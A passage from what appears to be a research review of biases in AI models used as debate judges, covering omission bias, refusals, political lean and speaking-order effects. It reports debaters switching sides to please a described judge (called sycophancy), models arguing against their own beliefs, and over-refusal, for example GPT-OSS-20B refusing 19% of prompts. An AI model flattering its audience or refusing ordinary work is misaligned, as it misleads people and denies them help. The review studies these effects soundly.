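Centaur is a useful control because it shows that fine-tuning doesn't always produce these biases. The base model's lack of bias is harder to interpret. A model that answered at random would also show no preference for inaction or for "no", so the result means little unless the base model's answers varied sensibly from one dilemma to the next. The paper describes its results as "some evidence" that chatbot fine-tuning induces the biases, and harmlessness training is only one part of that fine-tuning, which also teaches helpfulness,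 tone and format.

Other research suggests that chatbot training changes more than moral caution. The Decoder describes a study that compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 on data from about 208,000 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. The base models predicted people's behaviour better. Some of the difference between chatbots and people on moral dilemmas may therefore come from a general shift away from human behaviour rather than from safety training in particular.

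The bias towards "no" has also become less uniform. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* found that Claude Haiku 4.5 shared Claude Sonnet 4.5's strong bias with reasoning off, while Claude Sonnet 5, like GPT-5.6-Luna, leaned towards affirming what a question proposed. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted its pattern of biases. All of these models are chatbots, so chatbot training can't always produce a bias towards "no".

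An omission bias could matter a lot in debates, because most motions propose doing something. A judge that favours inaction would lean towards the speaker against the car ban. But *MillStone* found that models lean towards the "pro" side of contested issues, so a bias towards inaction in dilemmas about personal conduct may not carry over to policy debates.

### Instructions to sacrifice one person

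Omission bias concerns what a model chooses by default. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested whether an explicit instruction can override that default. They gave the benchmark's 90 dilemmas to ten small and medium-sized models, including Gemma 4 26B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model answered with no moral guidance, then with a ranked list of rules to follow strictly. Under one list, the model had to minimise harm to humans first, then to animals, then to robots.

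In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one. All ten models pulled the lever in more than 90% of runs. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large person in front of it. Nine of the ten models declined to push in most runs, even when they were instructed to minimise the number of people harmed. The models complied even less often when following the instructions meant throwing someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat or killing a healthy patient for organs.

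The arithmetic is the same in all four cases, and the models followed it when the harm was indirect, so they probably understood the rule. Singh and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the models to avoid outputs that resemble direct harm, and that this habit overrode the instruction.

The interpretation is reasonable, but they didn't test it by varying the training. People also find pushing someone worse than pulling a lever, so the models could have learned the distinction from human writing. Llama 3.1 8B was also trained as a chatbot, yet without guidance, the rule that best fitted its choices was minimising total harm.

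Some failures also look more like poor reasoning than an aversion to harm. In one scenario, Command-R 7B had to put human safety before robots, but it pushed a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four robots, reasoning that they could rescue people in future. A model that was only avoiding direct harm would have left the worker alone. Poor reasoning may also account for some of the cases (14% to 27%, depending on the model) in which a model chose the wrong action both with and without instructions.

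Refusals explain little of the reluctance to push. They made up less than 2.6% of replies for nine of the models. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, which refused 19.0% of all prompts and 28.9% of the medical ones. Singh and colleagues counted each refusal as a choice not to act, whereas *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* asked the model again to pick one of the options. The two methods could give quite different estimates of omission bias for a model that often refuses.

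CORDA asks models what they would do, while a debate judge only has to say who argued better. But a judge may have to apply a standard that conflicts with its habits, for example by deciding solely on which speaker showed that their policy would save more lives. If that speaker's policy involved killing someone, a judge that behaved like these models might ignore the standard.

### How judges treat refusals

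Harmlessness training might also lead judges to reward refusals. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) tested this by having GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B both judge 49,938 pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two answers to their own prompt. Pasch separated ethical refusals, which cite harm or morality, from technical ones, which cite a limitation such as no access to current news.

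The table shows how often each kind of answer won. The figures in brackets exclude ties, because users declared far more ties than the models did.

| Kind of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% (52%) | 46% (51%) | 50% (52%) |
| Ethical refusal | 8% (14%) | 31% (38%) | 27% (32%) |
| Technical refusal | 16% (26%) | 27% (31%) | 24% (27%) |

By raw win rate, ethical refusals won almost four times as often with the model judges as with users. Leaving out ties narrows this gap, but it remains large, while the gap for technical refusals nearly disappears. General leniency towards unhelpful answers therefore doesn't fully explain how the models judged ethical refusals. Even with the model judges, though, ethical refusals lost more often than they won.

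Pasch then adjusted for the length of each answer, its similarity to the prompt and the kind of answer it was compared with. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users as judges, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. Technical refusals lowered it by 20, 29 and 20 points, respectively. Users therefore penalized ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both models penalized them less.

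Pasch proposes that the judges recognise ethical refusals as the behaviour their own training rewarded, but says that the study doesn't identify the cause. The gap may also arise because the users had written the prompts and wanted answers, so they may have resented a moral objection, while the models were onlookers. Human onlookers might also be more forgiving than the users when a model refuses to help with something dangerous. Without their verdicts, it's hard to know how much of the gap is due to differences between models and people.

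These judges date from 2024, but the refusals they were lenient towards remain common. *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a 2026 classification of 3,200 replies, found that most models tested justified refusals on ethical grounds. Leniency towards refusals could help a debater who declines to defend an assigned position or replaces part of the argument with a warning. Pasch found no similar advantage for disclaimers attached to an answer, so the benefit may be limited to outright refusals.

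Safety measures can also prevent a verdict altogether. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt et al. (2026) used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge how heavily chatbots had moderated their answers. According to Lantern's summary of the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash was meant to be a third judge, but its safety system blocked every attempt. A filter outside the model may have been responsible, so this isn't necessarily an effect of training. Either way, blocking is a problem for researchers studying debates about abortion or war, because the blocked cases are unlikely to be a random sample.

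### The comparison that would settle it

No known study compares the same judge with and without harmlessness training on full moral debates. Tulu-3's stages mix safety training with other training, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of harmlessness training. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of a model on dilemmas, but without debaters. Neither *CORDA* nor Pasch varied the judge's training.

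To isolate the effect of safety training on a judge, researchers could start with a model that follows instructions but has had as little safety training as possible. They would train two copies on the same data, except that one copy would also get safety examples and the other an equal number of harmless examples of similar length and style. They would repeat this with several random seeds, since two training runs can differ by chance. Before the debates, they would check that both copies judge ordinary questions with known answers equally well.

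Both copies would then judge the same transcripts, in both speaking orders, with instructions to assess only the quality of the argument. Some motions should involve harmlessness, such as whether to legalise assisted dying, and others should not, such as whether schools should teach Latin. Results on the second group would show whether the training changed how the judge treats debates in general.

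Suppose the safety-trained copy sides with the more cautious debater in 70% of the harm-related debates and the other copy does so in 58%. On the ordinary motions, the safety-trained copy sides with the debater defending the status quo in 55% of debates and the other copy in 53%. The extra effect on harm-related debates is (70 − 58) − (55 − 53) = 10 percentage points. Blind ratings of the arguments by people with opposing views on each motion would help show whether the extra verdicts went to worse arguments. The researchers should also record ties and refusals separately, because safety training might make a judge pick a winner less often without making it favour either side.

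Training many copies is expensive. A cheaper but partial test would be to suppress refusal inside a finished model and compare its verdicts before and after. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues that Singh and colleagues cite, suggests that this is possible. The test would show whether the tendency to refuse affects judging, but the model could keep any beliefs it had learned from its safety data.

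## Scoring political arguments from left and right

Chat training can also move a model's politics. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put policy questions from a large survey of US voters to three models before and after chat training. Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B mostly landed near the middle of the electorate before the training, and all three landed near the average strong Democrat after it. The base models landed near the middle because they gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, which isn't the same as holding moderate views.

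These are opinions that models state when asked, and they may not match how the models score arguments. A model could state support for the car ban and still give the speech against it a higher score. A gap in scores may also have a cause other than bias, such as the better sourcing in the vegetarian essay that GPT-4o favored. Claims about political bias often fail to distinguish between a model's stated opinions, its scores for other people's arguments, and the reasons those scores differ.

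### Left of whom?

Even a model's stated opinions are left-wing or right-wing only in comparison with someone else's. Aldahoul and colleagues asked 43 models to vote on 1,221 congressional bills as legislators, decide 1,749 Supreme Court cases as justices, and answer 46 survey questions as voters. They then placed the models on the same scales as real legislators, justices, and voters.

Compared with legislators, the models looked moderate on the main party dimension but liberal on a second one, usually associated with civil rights. Most also looked moderate compared with Supreme Court justices, although every model was to the left of Chief Justice Roberts. Compared with voters, every model was on the Democratic side, and some were well to the left of the average strong Democrat.

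The Supreme Court comparison may understate the differences. Most models agreed with Democratic and Republican appointees at similar rates, but many cases end in unanimous or nearly unanimous decisions. A model that agrees with a unanimous court agrees with both groups of appointees, so these cases bring the two rates closer regardless of the model's political leaning.

The choice of comparison also changed how the models ranked against each other. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models when voting on bills, close to the centre on court cases and among the most liberal on the survey. Phi 3.5 MoE was among the most liberal on bills and the most conservative on the survey. Moving the centre can't explain this alone, because it shifts every model by the same amount and doesn't change their order. The questions and the assigned role also changed, so none of the three rankings measures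 a model's politics in general.

Even a single electorate has more than one centre. Aldahoul and colleagues also used a scale that puts the average strong Democrat at 0 and the average strong Republican at 1. The median voter is at about 0.30, so a model at 0.40 would be left of the midpoint between the parties but right of the median voter.

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) had two American and two Chinese models write letters, reports and stories about 60 issues concerning the United States or China. Each model received 36,000 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. On issues concerning China, the share of texts that were entirely favourable rose from 10.9% in English to 30.2% in Chinese for DeepSeek-V3, and from 7.0% to 16.7% for Llama 3.3.

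On average, the language of the prompt made slightly more difference than the country the model came from (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.066 against 0.056). With only two models per country, the country figure could reflect differences between companies as much as between countries. The language result is more worrying for anyone using a model judge, because a check for political lean in English may not hold when the same model reads a debate in Chinese. But these models were writing texts, and Lim and Röttger didn't test whether they would also score other people's arguments differently.

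### Judges that agree on the wrong midpoint

Researchers also use model judges to place texts on the political spectrum. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chosen because they were respectively the rightmost, the leftmost and a fairly central model in the paper's own tests. Each judge rated a text from 0 to 20 on five traits counted as left-wing, such as egalitarianism, and five counted as right-wing, such as deference to authority. A weighted sum of the ratings gave a score from −100 (entirely right-wing) to +100 (entirely left-wing).

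To calibrate the judges, Khetan and Khetan wrote a left-wing, a right-wing and a balanced control text, which received average scores of +50.1, −62.3 and +15.5 respectively. The judges easily distinguished the three texts but placed the balanced one clearly on the left, more than 20 points from the midpoint of the two partisan scores (−6.1).

On the model responses in the main benchmark, the judges agreed closely, with weighted kappas of 0.84 to 0.91. This doesn't show that their midpoint is right, because kappa only compares the judges with each other. If every judge added 15 points to every text's score, their agreement would not change. Choosing judges with different politics is a sensible precaution, but all three judges here scored the balanced text left of zero, including the one that had seemed most right-wing.

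The scoring scheme may be responsible for much of this. "Nuanced pragmatism" counts as a left-wing trait with a weight of 0.875, and "moral certainty" counts as a right-wing trait with a weight of 1. A balanced text will almost inevitably show a lot of the first and little of the second. Take a text that gets 18 for pragmatism, 3 for certainty and a neutral 10 for everything else. The scheme subtracts 10 from each rating and applies the weights:

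(18 − 10) × 0.875 + (3 − 10) × (−1) = 7 + 7 = 14

This is nearly the score that the balanced text received, and it requires no political lean in the judges at all.

Khetan and Khetan also write that the judges "strongly penalize right responses", but on this scale a score of −62.3 means only that the judges found the text very right-wing, which may be accurate. With one text per position, we can't tell whether the right-wing text was more extreme than the left-wing one or the judges exaggerated. The balanced text may also have leaned left. The three judges' scores for it had a standard deviation of just 1.59, but this measures how much they varied on one text, not how they would score another. A better calibration would use dozens of texts for each position, on many topics, and have readers from both parties confirm which ones are balanced.

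### Party and speaking style in presidential debates

Jenny, Billeter and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to explain a gap in scores for real arguments in *Exploring the Jungle of Bias*. They sampled 150 excerpts of about 1,900 words each from transcripts of US presidential and vice-presidential debates going back to 1960. GPT-3.5 rated each speaker from 0 to 1 on about a hundred attributes, including clarity, respectfulness and several versions of an overall score, and Democrats scored higher on average.

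The size of the gap depended on what the model rated. When it rated the quality of a speaker's arguments, the correlation between the score and being a Democrat was 0.47. When it rated whether the arguments improved the debate, the correlation was 0.17. Squaring these correlations shows that about 22% of the variation in scores goes with party for the first question and about 3% for the second. A researcher could report either correlation as the model's political bias.

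Jenny and colleagues then asked whether speaking style could account for the gap. Their main tool was the partial correlation, which estimates how strongly two things are related once a third is held constant:

partial correlation = (r_PS − r_PC × r_SC) / √[(1 − r_PC²)(1 − r_SC²)]

The correlation between party and the combined score was 0.43. If clarity correlated at 0.5 with being a Democrat and at 0.7 with the score (invented figures), the partial correlation between party and score, holding clarity constant, would be (0.43 − 0.35)/0.62, or about 0.13. Clarity would then account for most of the apparent effect of party.

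The researchers made this kind of comparison across all the attributes and drew a network of the strongest dependencies. The network had no direct link from party to score, so they concluded that simple correlations may exaggerate political bias. They also noted that a correlation between party and score needn't be a bias, since people with different ways of speaking may join different parties.

GPT-3.5 supplied both the scores and the style ratings. If it was biased toward Democrats, it may have rated them as clearer for that reason, and holding clarity constant would then remove part of the bias the researchers were looking for. The transcripts also labelled each turn with the speaker's name, so the model could have used prior information about the candidates. The adjustment would be much more convincing if people of both parties rated clarity from transcripts without names.

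Differences in style can also produce an unfair scoring gap between parties, even if the judge prefers neither. Jenny and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5's scores depended heavily on formal qualities such as coherence and objectivity, and little on emotion. If one party's speakers rely more on emotional appeals, a judge that ignores those appeals will give that party lower scores.

### Four judges, two encyclopedias

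A larger study, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), compares Wikipedia with Grokipedia, which xAI's model Grok writes. It covers both sites' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world. Four judges rated every article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). The prompt defined neutrality much as Wikipedia's policy does, for example as presenting significant viewpoints in proportion and not stating contested claims as facts.

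The table shows how often each judge called an article neutral and the average size of its bias ratings, regardless of direction.

| Judge | Neutral, Grokipedia | Neutral, Wikipedia | Average bias, Grokipedia | Average bias, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Grok-4 | 65.6% | 70.0% | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
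| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.1% | 89.7% | 0.20 | 0.13 |

These judges disagree badly about how biased the articles are, which is the opposite of the problem in *PoliticsBench*. Claude rated 85% of the Grokipedia articles as slanted, while DeepSeek rated only 16% that way. All four judges gave the same rating in just 24% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for any number of raters, was 0.40. Yet all four rated Grokipedia as the less neutral of the two.

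In a comparison between sources, the judges' shared ranking matters more than their disagreement about score levels. Vlahos and colleagues subtracted each judge's rating of the Grokipedia article from its rating of the Wikipedia article on the same politician. If a judge dislikes a politician and rates every article about that person a point higher for favourable bias, the subtraction removes the extra point.

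They then related the ratings to experts' assessments of each politician's party, so no model decided who counted as right-wing. Grokipedia's articles were 0.22 points more favourable to politicians for each standard deviation their party was further right on economics. Wikipedia's articles showed no significant effect of economic position, but were slightly more favourable (0.08 points) to politicians from parties that support gay and transgender equality.

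The subtraction does not remove every kind of bias in a judge. A judge might rate warm language about a conservative minister as biased but not the same language about a progressive one. It would then find more bias on whichever site praises conservatives more. Four judges with this same bias would agree with one another, and Vlahos and colleagues had no human ratings to check them against. Lim and Röttger, by contrast, chose their classifier by testing six models on 500 texts that people had labelled.

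Vlahos and colleagues treat Grok's verdict on its own encyclopedia as especially strong evidence that the bias is in the articles. The verdict does count against simple self-preference, but Grok also reported the smallest difference between the two sites, so it may still have been lenient towards its own writing.

The wording of the prompt seems to have mattered less. When the researchers removed the definition of neutrality and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed the same.

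*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026), a follow-up, used a specialised text classifier instead of general-purpose judges. For every sentence in the biographies of 1,614 American politicians, the classifier estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. The first probability minus the second rose with how conservatively the politician had voted in Congress, about twice as steeply on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia's biographies of the most conservative politicians scored further to the right, and its biographies of the most liberal politicians scored further to the left.

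This adds to the audit's finding that Grokipedia favours the economic right. An article can sound more liberal without describing a liberal politician more favourably. The audit also covered politicians from many countries.

Koch and Posztos acknowledge that the classifier can't distinguish an author who takes a side from one who describes someone else's position. The probability it gave one sentence about a Republican governor signing an abortion law rose from near 0 to near 1 when the sentence called him "a longstanding pro-life advocate", which may be a fair description. A speaker who carefully sets out the opposing case before answering it could confuse a debate judge in the same way.

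### Graders that developers use

The largest developers now rely on model judges to check their products for political bias. They have a legal reason to care, since a US executive order of July 2025 aims to keep "woke" AI out of government use. However, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that it was unclear how companies could comply.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. Each pair contains the same request written from opposing sides, such as a request for an essay defending each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the two replies on even-handedness, acknowledgment of opposing views, and refusals.

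According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader assesses even-handedness by comparing two responses and choosing between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful". It judges arguments on evidence and persuasiveness, and explanations on accuracy, clarity and completeness. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%.

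This grader usually calls a tie, whereas the pairwise judges on the No-Consensus Benchmark rarely did. The two tests used different models and different criteria, and two essays can be equally helpful to the people who asked for them even if one makes the better argument.

On a sample of the replies, the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Most pairs were ties, however, and Anthropic reports a kappa of only 0.55 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which implies that the two would agree about 82% of the time by chance.

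People agreed with each other 85% of the time in a similar exercise. Anthropic reasonably concludes from this that models are more consistent than human raters, but the figure doesn't measure how often the Claude grader agrees with people.

The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply only observed that the issue was complicated and never did what the user had asked, or in which one essay had noticeably more evidence than the other. Claude failed these pairs. Both graders used the same rubric, but GPT-5 seems to have given more weight to whether the replies were polite and neutral, and Claude to whether both users got equally good work.

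A grader with a political lean would distort the test, and high agreement wouldn't rule this out. If the grader gives left-wing essays extra credit, a model that writes equally good essays for both sides will look biased to the left, while one that writes slightly better essays for the right will look even-handed. A developer that trained its model to pass the test would then be teaching it to write slightly better essays for the right.

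OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) grades single replies to about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five political slants each. GPT-5, in its reasoning mode, checks each reply for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving the model's own political opinions, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, with 0 as the ideal. The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored up to 0.107 and 0.138, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models score about 30% lower.

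OpenAI wrote example answers to illustrate what it meant by objectivity, but even these didn't score 0, the ideal on its scale. The balanced text in *PoliticsBench* also missed the ideal score, so comparisons between models are more informative than any single score. OpenAI used the example answers to refine the grader but gives no figure for how well the grader agrees with people. It also used a GPT-5 model to grade other GPT-5 models, so self-preference may have affected the scores.

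OpenAI found that emotionally charged liberal questions pulled the models further from objectivity than charged conservative ones did. This gap is hard to explain. The models may be more willing to go along with liberals, the liberal questions may have been more provocative, or the grader may have been quicker to notice slant in the replies to them. OpenAI doesn't separate these explanations, but having liberal and conservative readers rate how provocative each question is would at least test the second.

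This kind of grading has become routine. A 2026 Anthropic system card (the safety document published with a new model) still has a section on political bias and even-handedness.

### Should both sides get the same average score?

A simple standard of fairness is that speeches from the left and the right should receive the same score on average. Its advantage is that nobody has to decide which arguments were better. It makes most sense where a coin toss assigns sides, as in many debating competitions, because over enough debates good and bad speakers will be spread evenly between left and right, so skill can't explain a lasting gap.

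The motions can still favour one side, because on some questions that side has better evidence. If the left has the better evidence in 30 of 50 debates and the right in the other 20, and a scrupulous judge always gives the better-supported side 7 and the other 5, the left will average (30 × 7 + 20 × 5)/50 = 6.2 and the right 5.8. To equalise the averages, the judge would have to reward weaker arguments. Equal averages are an even less suitable standard for politicians' speeches than for tournament speeches, because politicians choose their own positions instead of having them assigned by a coin toss, which would even out ability between the sides.

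Equal averages can also hide unequal treatment. Aldahoul and colleagues found that Mistral Large took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. If its scores followed its opinions, it could favour the left in some debates and the right in others, and its average scores for the two sides might still match. Similarly, Koch and Posztos found that Democrats' biographies were, on average, no further left or right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, but only because shifts in each direction cancelled out.

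Some researchers doubt that a neutral standard exists. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) argues that true neutrality is impossible, since a moderate view is a political position like any other, but that developers can approximate it. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford Graduate School of Business, adds that a model that stays neutral may reinforce the status quo. A judge that demanded more proof from whichever side wants a change would do the same. Many debating formats deliberately set this higher burden, but it favors conservatives on some motions and progressives on others.

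Hall's own research measures models' political slant by how people perceive it. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, he and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning, and that a small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral and more trusted. Developers care about these perceptions, but a judge could gain the trust of both sides by flattering them equally.

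A more demanding test would compare how scores respond to the same change on each side. Researchers could delete the main piece of evidence from a left-wing and a right-wing speech and measure how far each score falls. If, across many pairs with evidence of similar weight, the left-wing speeches lose one point on average and the right-wing speeches lose three, the judge is applying a stricter standard to the right. This would be true even if the two sides had the same average score before the deletions.

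## Full debates before a fixed judge

Deleting evidence from a speech shows how much a judge values that evidence when nobody responds to it. In a full debate, the opponent can attack the evidence and the speaker can defend it. Researchers can test how much this exchange affects the verdict by keeping the judge fixed, changing who argues each side, and checking whether the same side keeps winning. Radharapu and colleagues found that tie rates depend on the judge, but that finding doesn't resolve this question.

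Carro, Mester and colleagues ran full debates on moral and opinion questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, a year before their study of factual debates. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, judged every debate.

### Measuring the debaters' beliefs

The researchers started with 250 moral scenarios and 50 opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked each debater each question five times, told it to take a clear stance, and recorded its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any question if at least one of the four models changed its answer, which left 145. A "belief" here is just a stable answer, and the researchers call their method relatively weak.

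This filter removes the questions on which models waver, which affects everything that follows. Few people would call some of the remaining questions divisive, such as whether a judge should take a bribe, whether a personal trainer should invent qualifications and whether to mock a stranger's height. Others are harder, such as whether a doctor hired by the police should castrate a sex offender.

### Three formats

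In the simultaneous debates, each debater made three speeches of about 200 words. Every pair debated each question twice, swapping sides, and the judge read each transcript in both orders. With six pairs, this produced 24 verdicts per question.

In the sequential debates, one debater chose a side and spoke first, and its opponent took the other side. The pair then debated again, with the opponent choosing a side and speaking first, for a total of 12 verdicts per question.

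In the consultancies, the judge questioned the lone model twice before deciding. Each of the four models argued each side once, so each question received eight verdicts.

The judge was instructed to decide both which debater made the more convincing case and which stance was right. Its final answer named only the stance it judged right, so it could not record that the debater on the other side had argued more convincingly.

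### The same side kept winning

The judge's usual stance on a question is the one it chose more often. It chose that stance in 84.5% of simultaneous debates, 85.9% of sequential debates and 77.7% of consultancies. These figures can't fall below 50%, and a judge choosing at random would average about 58% over 24 verdicts, 61% over 12 and 64% over 8. The consultancy verdicts were therefore closer to chance than the percentages suggest.

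Hearing only one side could also sway the judge quite often. The judge chose its usual stance in 77.7% of all consultancies. If it agreed with every consultant who argued for that stance, it must also have agreed with about 45% of those who argued for the opposite one.

The debaters' records also suggest that results depended more on the stance than on which model defended it. In simultaneous debates, o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 80% of the time, GPT-4o 69% and Claude Sonnet 4 61%, but these figures seem to leave out ties, in which both debaters did equally well on a question. The significance tests used only 185 results, excluding ties. Six pairs of debaters and 145 questions make 870 contests, so if each result is one contest, nearly four in five were ties. In many of these, the same side probably won whichever model defended it.

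### Prior belief or a stronger case

The paper concludes that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. That is plausible, but the study did not ask the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for its opinion before the debates. The judge may have chosen the same stance each time because that side had the better case. For example, an open-minded judge would rule against taking bribes in almost every debate, however skilfully a model defended them.

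Giving the same transcripts to judges known to disagree would help separate the two explanations. If the judges ended on the same side, that side probably had the stronger case.

Carro and colleagues came closer to this in their 2026 study of factual claims, which asked judges for a verdict before the debate. In some runs, they also gave the judge a true or false general belief about the topic. Hearing the debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 slightly further towards the belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false.

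Consultancy had the opposite effect. Accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when the judge's belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when it was false. On the moral questions, verdicts also varied more after consultancies than after debates. This may be because one side in a debate defends the judge's existing view, while a lone consultant may not.

Debate affected other judges differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy when given a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. These results are harder to interpret because judges were told to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if given strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its verdict may have been following the first instruction. The study shows that a belief can keep a verdict stable through a debate, but not that this happened with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

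### The second speaker's advantage

Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, so the second speaker would win about 145 if speaking order didn't affect the judge's decisions. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won significantly more than that. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The paper treats this as a bias in the judge, but the second speaker also had a real advantage. Over three rounds, it could answer all three of its opponent's speeches, while the first speaker could answer only two.

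The way debaters chose sides may also have contributed. Before choosing, the first speaker read a description of a judge whose views conflicted with its own beliefs, and it often switched sides to suit that judge. If both models in a pair made the same switch, the first speaker defended the same side in both debates, a side that neither model believed in and that the actual judge may also have rejected.

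Suppose the judge picks the generally accepted side in 85% of debates, regardless of speaking order, and the first speaker argues the other side in 60%. The second speaker then wins 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 15% = 57% of debates, or about 165 of 290. This advantage would be statistically significant even though speaking order had no effect. A fairer test would assign the sides at random and have each model defend each side as both first and second speaker.

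The second-speaker advantage may not hold in every format, since other studies have found different order effects. In *When Order Matters* (2026), groups of models reached an answer by majority without a separate judge, and a strong model had more influence when it spoke first than when it spoke last. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models debating abortion, climate change and gun violence leaned towards whichever partisan had spoken first, but this effect had mostly disappeared by their closing remarks.

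### Arguing with and against belief

All four debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The study measured this with Elo ratings, which are best known from chess and convert a difference in rating into a chance of winning:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

In simultaneous debates, o3 had a rating of 110.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had −88.3. The 199-point gap gives o3 a 76% chance of winning. Every model had a higher rating in debates where it defended its belief than in its other debates. Consultants also won more often when they argued for their beliefs, whether or not they had chosen the side.

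The paper takes this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But a debater that believes bribery is wrong also has the easier side to defend, and the judge may agree with it. Questions on which the debaters disagree would provide the best evidence. For example, if o3 believes a doctor should refuse to castrate the offender and Claude Sonnet 4 believes the opposite, the useful comparison would be whether o3 argues for refusal better than Claude does, after adjusting for their general skill. The published ratings don't separate these cases.

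However, GPT-5 rated the arguments that models wrote against their own beliefs as more relevant, clearer and better supported by evidence. It also found them more attacking. It compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written for opposite sides of a question, and it wasn't told which side the model believed.

The paper suggests that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, but notes that this idea comes from human psychology and may apply only partly to models. A debater arguing the harder side may also need more evidence, whether or not it believes that side.

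The two results are compatible because the judges had different tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the right stance, while GPT-5 had to compare particular qualities of the arguments. A judge can consistently prefer one side even when the other side's arguments are better written. Nobody measured GPT-5's beliefs either, but if it shares the debaters' beliefs, it preferred arguments for conclusions it rejects. Its ratings would then also be evidence that its beliefs did not strongly affect its scores in this task.

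### Choosing a side to suit the judge

In one example, a model put duty above retribution, and the researchers described the judge as a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. All four models often chose the side they didn't believe in when the prompt included such a description, but rarely did when it didn't describe the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched sides more often as consultants, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debates.

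The prompt told the debaters that their goal was to convince the judge, so choosing the side the judge seemed likely to favour was a sensible way to follow it, although the paper calls this choice sycophancy.

The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, never received the description and was instructed to stay objective. The switching therefore shows how debaters adapt to the judge described to them, not how a judge with those views would rule. Switching may even have made them lose some debates, if Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to rule against the side the vigilante would have favored.

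### Advocates of different strength in legal cases

Suttle and Lillis varied the quality of the arguments more directly in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026). They chose 15 appeal cases on which the human judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both parties. Twenty judge set-ups, many of which differed only in how much the model reasoned, then read the facts and one argument for each party and decided who should win.

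The researchers assigned the advocates to the parties at random. If the arguments made no difference, each advocate would win about half its cases. They measured departures from this as follows:

persuadability = |wins by A − wins by B| / (2 × number of trials)

If A wins 75 of 100 trials, persuadability is (75 − 25)/200 = 0.25, out of a maximum of 0.5. The stronger advocate's win rate is persuadability plus 0.5.

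Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20, so the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of trials. Chance accounts for some of this imbalance. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that ignored the arguments would still score about 0.04, because the formula counts an imbalance in either direction. In the most uneven pairings, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won 63% to 91% of trials.

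The researchers also reversed the order of the parties. In a third test, they asked each judge for a verdict without any arguments, then showed it GPT-5.1's case for the other party. They ran this test with and without the judge's earlier verdict in the prompt. The table shows six of the set-ups.

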